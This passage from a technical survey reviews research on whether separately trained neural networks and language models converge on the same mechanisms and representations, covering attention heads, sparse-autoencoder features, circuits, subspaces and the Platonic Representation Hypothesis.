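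Their main argument is that a language model's outputs depend on the order of its examples, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order because it adds up the contributions of all the examples. The researchers gave LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, eight examples of a news-classification task in ten orders. Its outputs varied more with the order than they did when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the examples one at a time. Least squares, ridge regression and Newton's method on the full set of examples don't depend on order either, so this result is equally hard to reconcile with the rival accounts.

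Shen and colleagues also compared the words the model ranked most likely after reading the examples with those it ranked most likely after fine-tuning on them. The two lists overlapped less than those from two orderings of the same prompt. This is evidence against the claim that in-context learning has the same effect as fine-tuning. It leaves open whether a language model contains a much smaller model that it updates by gradient descent. The researchers tested two likely locations for this smaller model, but could not feasibly check every possible set of weights.

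Their argument from sparsity is weaker. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some of LLaMA's weight matrices to be zero, and far fewer are even close to zero. But rotating the residual stream would fill in those zeros without changing the computation, so counting zeros is a poor test of the mechanism.

### Networks that train other networks

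A learned optimizer is a network that computes changes to another network's weights. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained recurrent networks to do this on four tasks, from linear regression to classifying handwritten digits. For each weight, the optimizer received only the gradient and returned a change. The experiments therefore show what a network learns to do with gradients, but can't show that it would rediscover them.

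The researchers analysed the best optimizer for each task, and all four had outperformed carefully tuned standard methods on the measure used in training. They found several familiar techniques:

- Momentum adds a fading memory of past gradients to each new one. The optimizer's internal state contained a direction that faded slowly and shifted every update, as momentum does.
- Gradient clipping limits the effect of very large gradients. The optimizers' responses levelled off as gradients grew, although the one for linear regression rarely met gradients large enough for this to matter.
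- A learning-rate schedule changes the step size over time. In two of the four tasks, the optimizer's state followed a path that changed the step size even when the gradient was zero.

The learned optimizers also reduced the step size after large gradients, much as standard methods such as RMSProp do, but they used a new mechanism. RMSProp keeps an average of squared gradients. In the learned optimizers, repeated large gradients pushed the internal state into a region where the response to any gradient was weaker. The digit optimizer also used different step sizes for different layers, though Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this finding is only a correlation.

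This is evidence about the internal mechanisms for momentum and step sizes, because the researchers traced how the state changed and how each change affected the updates. Some evolved programs also shrink the step size during training, so two very different searches found this method, though both were given gradients. The researchers studied only the best optimizer for each task, so it is unclear how often training finds each mechanism.

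### Temporal-difference learning in context

Transformers can also learn from rewards within a prompt. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, gave a linear transformer a record of situations and rewards and trained it to predict the total future reward from a new situation. They first proved that each layer could carry out one step of temporal-difference learning. If φ describes the current situation, φ′ the next one and R the reward, the step is

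w ← w + α(R + γw · φ′ − w · φ)φ,

where α is the step size and γ is the discount. This is not gradient descent, because it treats the later prediction as fixed. A true gradient step on the squared error would replace the final φ with φ − γφ′, so it would adjust both predictions. The same transformer could carry out this alternative, known as the residual gradient method.

Wang and colleagues then trained a three-layer network, with the same weights in each layer, on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. Averaged over 30 seeds, the trained weights closely matched the temporal-difference construction, apart from scale. The network implemented temporal-difference learning although it could have implemented the other method. That known alternative makes this a better test of convergence than the single attention layer for regression.

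Temporal-difference learning emerged only when both the features and the pattern of movement between situations varied across tasks. This fits the task view and resembles Chalmers's finding that evolved rules became general only when they had to work on many tasks.

However, Wang and colleagues also used temporal-difference learning to train the transformer's weights. This outer learning rule may have favoured the same rule inside the network. They prove that, for a single layer and under certain assumptions, once training enters a family of weight settings that includes temporal-difference learning, it stays there. They do not prove that training will reach this family. A direct test would be to train identical networks on the same tasks with the residual gradient method, or with the correct values as targets. If temporal-difference learning still appeared inside them, the outer rule could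 not explain it.

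## Do separately trained language models share heads, features and subspaces?

Networks trained only on regression or reward prediction provide weak evidence about language models, so researchers have also compared language models with one another. These comparisons range from single attention heads to subspaces, which are sets of directions in a network's activity that involve many neurons.

### Attention heads

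The induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, is the best-known candidate for a universal component of language models. It continues sequences that have appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Quill" and later the word "Ada" again. One head, which attends to the token just before each position, records at "Quill" that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", an induction head attends to the position with that record and copies "Quill" as the prediction. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in transformers of many sizes, but they were looking for one kind of head, and the others might not recur across models.

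Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared every head. They trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, using 50 seeds for each configuration with two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each with 12 layers. A head's attention pattern on a prompt is a table that gives the weight each token places on each earlier token. Because the rows and columns stand for the prompt's own tokens, tables from two models line up without any adjustment. The matching score for a head h has four steps:

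1. Compute the cosine similarity between h's table and the table of a head in another seed's model. It is 1 if the two are proportional and 0 if they place no weight in the same cells.
2. Average this over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the highest average among all heads in the same layer of the other model.
4. Average these best matches over all the other seeds.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, and scores were higher in the last layers than in the middle ones. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly.

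A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a baseline. A head that attends equally to every token so far does a different job from one that attends only to the previous token, but their cosine similarity is 0.68 on a five-token prompt, because such a small attention table leaves little room to differ. On a 50-token prompt it is 0.30. Bali and colleagues found that scores dropped sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and some of that drop may come from how the score is calculated. Heads in early and late layers also resembled other heads in the same layer, which makes a good match easier to find. The lower scores in the middle layers may therefore reflect more specialised heads as well as less agreement between models.

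Weight decay made the heads more consistent across seeds. The gain was clear in models with 8 or 12 layers and in all models without multilayer perceptrons. The models predicted text about equally well with or without weight decay. Since the task and data stayed the same, the training method must have influenced how far the heads converged.

The residual stream was more consistent than the heads that write to it. This fits Yamins and Nayebi's theory, which predicts linear alignment in the residual stream. However, Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with centred kernel alignment, and its scores are not on the same scale as those for the heads. The theory also predicts that heads will match when a network has no spare capacity. The middle layers fit that prediction poorly, unless these models had spare capacity.

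### Neurons and sparse features

Single neurons match across models much less than heads do. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. Those few usually had a clear interpretation. The others may still carry shared information, since a network can spread one feature over many neurons.

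Researchers use sparse autoencoders to recover features of this kind. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each pattern of activity in the language model as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers treat each direction as one feature and try to work out which inputs activate it.

The dictionary depends heavily on the autoencoder's random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same activity from the same language model. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features varied more than an older type that penalizes activity, even at the same level of sparsity. Because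 the language model stayed the same, all of these differences came from the autoencoders, so failing to match features between two language models is weak evidence that the models differ.

The features that recur seem to be the important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict text. Unstable features had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. As a group, though, the unstable features occupied subspaces that did recur, so two autoencoders can learn the same subspace but different features within it.

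Features can also match across architectures. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with Mamba, which has no attention and instead carries a running summary of the text from token to token. Most of the features that sparse autoencoders found in the two architectures were similar. Mamba also contained induction circuits structured like those in transformers, except that it consistently writes information about a token into its summary one position late. These searches are more independent than two training runs of one transformer with different seeds, but they still share gradient descent and the general statistics of text.

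### Number codes

Language models often represent numbers with periodic codes, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at these periods in every trained system they examined, including transformers, Mamba, LSTMs and older word embeddings that contain no deep network. They also found the same peaks in a count of how often each number appears in the training text, probably because people favour round numbers.

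A peak can therefore appear without the network having learned anything useful about remainders. Suppose two codes each assign one value to every whole number from 0 to 7. The first gives the even numbers the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the odd numbers 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The second uses the number itself as the value. In both codes, every odd number's value is 1 above that of the even number before it, so the signal with period 2 is equally strong. A cutoff at 0.5 separates odd from even in the first code, but no single cutoff does so in the second. Fu and colleagues prove in general that a linear classifier needs some periodic signal to separate remainders, but that no amount of signal guarantees it will succeed.

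A model was counted as having a usable code if a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. For remainders after division by 10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifiers scored 85 on a transformer with 300 million parameters and 78 on a linear-attention model. They scored at chance on an LSTM trained on the same text, although its signal at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. Adding residual connections to the LSTM gave it a usable code, so the architecture influenced whether the networks converged on this code.

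The training text mattered too. Fu and colleagues altered it in several ways and retrained the transformer each time:

| Training text | Score for remainders after division by 10 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| Context cut to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Context cut to two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged between texts | 28.8 |
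| Every number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The periodic peaks remained after each of these changes, so anyone who compared only the peaks would have concluded that all the networks had learned the same thing.

Networks trained only on addition provide a test of the task view. The tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits, so adding numbers of up to nine digits requires addition modulo 1,000 in each group, apart from carries. Transformers trained on this task developed almost perfect codes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 with both optimizers tested. When every sum stayed below 1,000, the networks didn't need modular addition, and their codes varied with the optimizer and the seed. In base 15, networks instead learned codes for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. The networks agreed more when the task specifically required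 modular addition, as the task view predicts, though the main comparison had only two seeds per optimizer.

### Circuits

A circuit should be a better sign of a shared mechanism than a code, because it includes the connections between parts. But running a circuit-finding program repeatedly on one model can produce different circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again. The model had to supply the target, a typical task for induction heads.

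The program starts with all the connections between a model's heads and perceptrons. It replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran it separately on common and rare words, three times for each condition. In the largest model, two circuits for words of similar frequency shared on average only 39% of the connections in either one, compared with 37% for words of different frequencies.

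Despite this, the circuits were largely interchangeable. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested them on new words of the same frequency, average accuracy stayed within 2% of the original. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the typical induction pattern appeared in every condition's circuit. The program had kept the central mechanism each time but selected different redundant routes.

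A test that never finds differences would also produce this result. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and their method detected the difference. They also warn that many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected head, even if the program selected only one. Doing so raised the accuracy of the common core by as much as 85 percentage points, so a list of shared heads can make an incomplete circuit look complete.

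### Subspaces

If neurons, features and connections all vary, the shared part may be a subspace. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for the smallest subspace that can support a task. The method records a layer's activity on many inputs in a table H, and the sensitivity of the output to each direction of activity in a table J. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions in HJᵀ. A direction ranks highly only if the activity varies along it and the output depends on it. The top few directions form the candidate core.

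The core is sufficient if the model can still do the task when only the core's share of the activity remains, and necessary if removing that share reduces performance to near chance.

Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers, from different seeds, on sequences of four symbols in which each symbol depended only on the one before. The networks' weights had almost nothing in common. In each network, three of the 64 dimensions formed a core that was necessary and sufficient for the task. The three cores lay at angles of 75° to 90° to one another, but their canonical correlations averaged about 0.99.

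That agreement was almost inevitable. The best prediction depends only on the current symbol, so a core needs just four points, one for each symbol. A linear map and a shift can turn any four points that span three dimensions into any other four that do, and canonical correlation ignores such changes. The large angles are also unsurprising, because two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap very little. The experiment shows that the method can recover a known answer, but it is poor evidence that networks converge when a task allows different solutions.

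Modular addition allows such a choice because networks can solve it using different sets of frequencies. In networks trained to add modulo 53, Schiffman found the Clock's rotations, again at frequencies that differed between runs. When training continued with weight decay for ten times as long, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the networks came to use nearly all 26 possible frequencies. Long training might therefore remove one difference between runs, since networks that use every frequency can't differ in which ones they use.

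Schiffman measured how much six language models preferred "are" and "were" to "is" and "was": three sizes of GPT-2, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In every model, a single direction in a late layer controlled this preference. The table gives the probability that a model favours plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one; chance is 50%.

| Change to the model | Probability, across the six models |
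|---|---|
| Keep only the agreement direction | At least 91% |
| Remove the agreement direction | At most 25% |
| Reverse the agreement direction | At most 10% |

After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The reversal also caused agreement errors with verbs that Schiffman had not used to find the direction. Positions along the direction correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between the GPT-2 models, and at 0.62 to 0.94 across model families.

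These interventions show that the direction affects the output, but they are weaker evidence that the models share an algorithm. All six models usually choose the right verb, so each must have some quantity late in its computation that separates singular from plural. The correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effects of the number of the subject and of a distracting noun, which suggests that the models share more than the correct answer. The models could still find the subject in different ways before this stage.

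Another of Schiffman's experiments examines two stages of a computation. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". The same six models had one core at the repeated name and another at the end of the prompt. Schiffman fitted a linear map from the first core to the second and used it to predict how the second would respond when the first was altered. A model's own map predicted 77% of the response on average, and a map from another model predicted 60% after Schiffman aligned the two models' activity. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than matching end states, because it compares the step from one stage to the next.

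### Is the difference only a rotation?

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) proposes that models trained from different seeds learn the same function in residual streams that differ only by a rotation. To test this, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one of nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models, each trained from a different seed, and applied it to the others. In most of the layers tested, it reconstructed their activations less accurately than a constant guess would. After a single best-fitting rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

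Good reconstruction is a weak test of shared features, however. In a smaller transformer, McCann's autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance even for random noise with the same average and overall spread as the real activity. A rotation could therefore look successful even if it aligned only the overall shape of the activity in two models. Comparing how individual features fire is more informative. After rotation, the average correlation between seeds in feature firing rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, so much of the difference between seeds remained.

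One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the proposal. Although the rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, at least 99% of the dictionary directions in the intermediate layers already matched a direction in another seed's dictionary before any rotation, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. Among a few thousand random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match would usually score below 0.2. This may be because the autoencoders started from the same random dictionary and many entries barely changed during training.

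Rotation also can't explain the differences between attention heads, because rotating the whole residual stream, along with the weights that read from it, doesn't change attention patterns. In the smaller transformer, McCann searched for swaps, rescalings and rotations that would align the weights from different seeds, but large differences remained.

### Can a mechanism be identified at all?

These comparisons assume that each network has one correct description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is true. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check for either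 "a without b" or "b without a".

Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks in a network that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. On average, each subnetwork's units could be read as logic gates in 536 consistent ways. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for units whose states matched the intermediate steps and that had the predicted effects when changed. Both algorithms fit, with a total of 159 perfect ways to map them onto units.

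Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Both results fit the idea that spare capacity allows more explanations and extra tasks rule some out.

XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so several descriptions can easily fit the same network. Researchers have more chances to rule descriptions out when larger models perform richer tasks. The Pythia circuits show that some ambiguity persists at larger scale, but those circuits each seemed to capture only part of the same computation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the goal is to predict or control a network. Uniqueness matters more for claims of convergence, because if one network fits two incompatible algorithms,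 finding that another network fits one of them does not establish that the two networks work alike.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to compare mechanisms without describing them first. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they alter parts of a model that its circuit doesn't use, which produces variants with the same mechanism. To compare two models, they check whether each model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer, and 1 if each is closer half the time, because the representations then provide no evidence that the mechanisms differ.

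The score was calibrated on transformers programmed by hand to check whether ten numbers include each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the numbers and two counted them. The sorting programs scored 0.43 against one another on average, but only 0.01 against the counting programs, so the score reflected a known difference in algorithm.

Sun and Toneva then used the same task of predicting "Mary" to compare GPT-2 and Pythia models. Average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between them was 0.13. Earlier circuit studies had also found one mechanism in GPT-2 and another in Pythia. These differences seem to conflict with Schiffman's results, but Schiffman looked for a common core and did not study Pythia, while Sun and Toneva compared fuller representations. Two families could share the main steps and still carry them out differently. The score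 also depends on knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and the work on Pythia shows that this can be uncertain.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers could start by analysing one model several times, as Paulo and Belrose did with autoencoders. The agreement between those analyses is the most they could expect to find between two models. They would then compare models that differ only in their seed, and after that change the architecture and the training text one at a time. They would also need models deliberately given different mechanisms, to show how low agreement falls in that case.

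To test whether separately trained language models use the same algorithm, researchers should choose a task that can be solved by at least two algorithms with different intermediate steps, and write those algorithms down before looking inside any model. They could then alter one step and check whether later steps change as they would under each algorithm, or swap intermediate states between models. Testing on inputs unlike the training text would also help, because algorithms that agree on familiar examples may fail on different unfamiliar ones.

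The task view would be favoured if nearly all the models used one algorithm. Different algorithms across seeds of the same architecture would favour the path view, and different algorithms across architectures would favour the search-space view. If models had different heads, neurons and features but responded alike when researchers altered a step of the algorithm, they would share only an abstract algorithm.

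## Do networks become more alike as they improve?

Comparisons of heads, features and subspaces measure how much today's models share, and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that networks will share more as they grow and improve. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on one statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different data, for different purposes, or from images in one case and text in another. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and networks learn a model of the reality that produced them.

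### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues first apply the contravariance principle to the number of tasks and the amount of data. They then argue that if a best representation exists, small networks may be unable to express it and so arrive at different approximations, while large networks can all reach it.

The claim that networks converge as they get larger seems to conflict with the evidence that spare capacity lets networks differ. Huh and colleagues respond with a third argument, that networks favour simple solutions and larger networks do so more strongly. The case for convergence through size therefore depends heavily on this simplicity bias.

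They also work out an idealized example, in which the world is a series of events and each event has exactly one image and one caption. Contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish things that occur close together from random pairs. Under suitable conditions, the dot product of the vectors it learns for a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If each makes up 10% of events and they occur together 4% of the time, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39. These probabilities are the same for the images as for the captions, so an image network and a text network learn the same dot products.

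Captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and a photograph can't easily convey a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical argument doesn't cover such cases. When they replaced short captions with more detailed ones, the language models' representations were more similar to those of vision models, which suggests that missing information limits convergence.

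### The original measurements

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs. They measured the similarity of two models by how much each photograph's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between them. Models that did well on more of the 19 image tasks tested were more like one another. However, 60 of the 78 models were trained contrastively on various photographic and synthetic datasets. Training on synthetic images could have made a model both less competent and less like the others, so these results don't isolate the effect of competence.

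Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. They found each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then measured the overlap. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those in the vision models. The scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1, so about 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak alignment.

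### Correcting the scores for size

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes, one of which is width. If two networks' activity consists of unrelated random numbers, the uncorrected centred kernel alignment between them is still above zero, and it rises with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. Width doesn't affect the chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap, which is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs.

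The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

The correction has four steps:

1. Shuffle the captions so that images and captions no longer correspond, using the same shuffle for every layer.
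2. Recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and take the highest.
3. Repeat this many times and find the value τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed.
4. Replace the original score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if s is below τ.

A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 would fall to 0.17 after correction, so most of the apparent similarity would be due to chance. A score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 would fall only to 0.14.

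Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same number of Wikipedia images and captions as Huh and colleagues did. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ability.

| Score | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment, linear | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Best-rotation (Procrustes) distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
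| Nearest-neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The trend that Huh and colleagues reported therefore holds, because they relied mainly on nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models improve, they become more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between those inputs. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They say that convergence in the overall geometry largely disappears, though correlations of 0.39 and 0.45 could still reflect a weaker trend.

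*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* disputes the idea that only local neighbourhoods converge, finding that better models also agree more on relations that span the whole set of inputs. But it too finds that the trend weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances.

### Accuracy and universality in vision models

A larger study of vision models found no such trend. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran 162 models on the same 22,248 pictures of objects and measured how similarly each model represented every pair. They broke down each model's similarities into 50 dimensions. One dimension might be high for food, for example, and close to zero for everything else. A dimension's universality score is its average match with its counterparts in the other 161 models, corrected for chance.

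The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions scored well below the practical maximum. A model's average score had almost no correlation with its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or its number of parameters (0.08).

These findings may be compatible with those of Huh and colleagues, who compared models of similar competence with one another and included some very weak ones. Untrained networks scored near zero in the newer study, so training does make networks more alike. The increase may level off once a model recognizes objects reasonably well. The newer study also tested similarity by matching separate dimensions, while Huh and colleagues counted shared neighbours.

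People judged that most of the universal dimensions represented a type of object, often combined with a visual property, but they found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal ones. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting the activity of neurons in a high-level visual area of macaque brains (a correlation of 0.74). A model's accuracy is a poorer guide to how well it predicts this activity. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes work showing that vision models above about 70% accuracy on a standard test fit such neurons less well as they become more accurate. Mineault also suggests that models and brains may share a small core of dimensions while models have many others, each too weak to affect the usual scores much.

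### Noise and the amount of data

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, examine the link between similarity and performance in a case simple enough to calculate. Two identical linear networks learn the same rule from separate, noisy samples. Let α be the number of examples divided by the number of inputs to the network, and let S be the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Under simplifying assumptions, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

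ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1,
ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

With S = 5, the correlation is 0.36 at α = 0.5, falls to zero at α = 1, and rises to 0.83 at α = 2. At α = 1, the network has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, including the noise. Its error on new data also peaks there, so similarity and performance get worse together.

Greater similarity did not always come with better performance. Networks that learned from stronger signals were more alike, but with α above 1 they were no more accurate on new data, and with few examples they had larger errors. The larger errors may partly reflect the units of error, since missing half of a strong signal produces a larger error than missing half of a weak one.

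Umar and Laio found a similar pattern in networks that classified photographs. The two networks in each pair learned from non-overlapping sets of images, and incorrect labels made them less alike. If developers train newer models on cleaner data, the models could therefore become better and more alike without either change causing the other.

### Moving an internal state between language models

A similarity score doesn't show whether one network can use another's representation. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) recommends testing this with model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. If the combined network works, the two representations are compatible, although the connecting layer may perform some of the computation itself.

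In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) limited the connection to a rotation and a single change of scale. They tested it on factual recall, which works somewhat like a table lookup. The early and middle layers build a state at the subject's name, and later layers use it to retrieve the answer.

Suppose one model, the recipient, reads "The capital of Germany is" and would normally answer "Berlin". The researchers take another model's state z at the word "France" and compute

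ẑ = m_B + sR(z − m_A),

where m_A and m_B are the two models' average states, R is the rotation and s is the scale. They put ẑ in place of the recipient's state at "Germany" and let its remaining layers run as usual. The swap succeeds if the recipient answers "Paris".

The researchers calculated each rotation directly from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall, then tested it on other subjects. Across 20 pairs drawn from 12 language models, the median success rate was 41%. Inserting the recipient's own state for "France" worked 55% of the time, which is a better benchmark than 100%. Random and shuffled rotations succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. More flexible maps rarely did better, and a small trained network did worse in 11 of the 20 pairs.

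The rotations also work in chains. Mapping a state from model A to B and then from B to C kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of the direct map from A to C. This suggests that all three models share a structure, because errors should have built up along the chain if each rotation had relied on quirks of one pair of models. Rotations that used only 256 dimensions of each model kept a median of 74% of the full accuracy, which means much of that structure is fairly compact.

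In another test, using a rotated state from a second model, the recipient answered 18% of the questions whose answers were in its weights but which it normally could not recall. Its own state for the subject had not retrieved these facts.

The individual results give little sign that larger models are more compatible. Seven of the pairs had the same recipient, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Source of the state | Parameters (billions) | Success with the rotated state | Success with the recipient's own state |
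|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1-2B | 2 | 38% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 45% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 7 | 44% | 54% |
| GLM-4-9B | 9 | 46% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 41% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 40% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 27 | 35% | 50% |

The largest model had the lowest success rate. Each pair was tested on a different set of facts, so small differences mean little, but the success rate clearly doesn't rise with model size here.

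Factual recall is also a narrow test. The facts covered only 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and both models already knew them. The transplanted state mainly has to identify the subject, because the recipient's own weights supply the answer. Success shows that two models have compatible codes for France, but not that they reason alike about France or that either could use the other's state partway through a long calculation.

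### Translating embeddings without matching texts

Cheng and colleagues needed facts that both models had learned to fit each rotation. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduces vec2vec, which translates between text encoders without needing the same text from both. A text encoder turns a whole text into one vector, or embedding. Small adapters convert each encoder's vectors into a common space that vec2vec learns.

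One test used each translated vector to find its own text in a batch of about 8,000. The correct text ranked first 99% of the time, and the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the correct ones. Optimal transport, an existing method for matching two clouds of points, reached 0.70 but almost never ranked the correct text first. A fairly high average similarity therefore doesn't mean that a method can identify individual texts.

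To learn such a translation without pairs, the method must use regularities that both sets of vectors share. But both encoders take text as input, and the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts. The adapters are trained networks that can reshape a space in ways a rotation can't, so the translation can succeed even if the original geometries don't match closely. Success also doesn't show what either encoder would do with the translated vector.

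### A theorem about good views

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove a form of the hypothesis for joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. These networks learn to give similar embeddings to inputs that the designers pair together. In the basic case, the network h minimizes

the average of ‖h(z) − h(z′)‖² over all pairs of scenes z and z′,

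on the condition that each dimension of the embedding has mean zero and variance one and that the dimensions are uncorrelated. Without this condition, the network could give every input the same embedding.

Suppose one network sees only images and another sees only text, and every image or text identifies its scene. If the training pairs for both networks connect the same scenes equally often, the networks face the same problem, apart from how the scenes are presented. If that problem has only one solution up to rotation, two perfectly trained networks must learn representations that differ only by a rotation.

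The choice of pairs is therefore crucial. Balestriero and LeCun define good views as separate observations of related scenes, such as two people's captions for one photograph. Bad views are two altered copies of a single observation, such as one caption with different words hidden. Both copies keep the author's wording, so a network can match them partly by encoding that wording, which an image network has no access to.

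Next-token prediction, the usual way to train language models, resembles training on bad views. If a network represents the text so far as h and each possible next token v as a vector w_v, its loss when the correct token is y is

−h · w_y + log Σ exp(h · w_v), summed over all tokens v.

The first term pulls the text towards its correct continuation. The second penalizes high scores for all tokens, which keeps the network from treating them alike. Text and continuation come from the same document, so they share its style as well as its subject. Balestriero and LeCun argue that this is why language models align only partly with vision models. They present this as a prediction to test, because their theorem doesn't strictly cover next-token prediction.

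For the test, they trained small text networks on texts describing 940 million web images and measured the networks' nearest-neighbour overlap with DINOv2, a separately trained vision model.

| Text network | Parameters | Overlap with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, good views | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA, bad views, same texts | 109 million | 0.088 |
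| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |

Agreement with vision models is a poor measure of general ability, since a small text encoder agreed with them more than language models hundreds of times its size did. Even so, the encoder shared fewer than two of ten neighbours with DINOv2, and another run with a different training setting reached only 0.121. An image-captioning model wrote most of the texts, so some of the agreement may reflect visual information that it put into words.

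The training pairs also identify texts that describe the same image. To test whether this information alone was enough to increase overlap with an image network, Balestriero and LeCun trained a smaller next-token model on pairs of captions for the same image. The model's overlap barely changed, from 0.042 to 0.043, so how a network uses the pairs seems to matter too.

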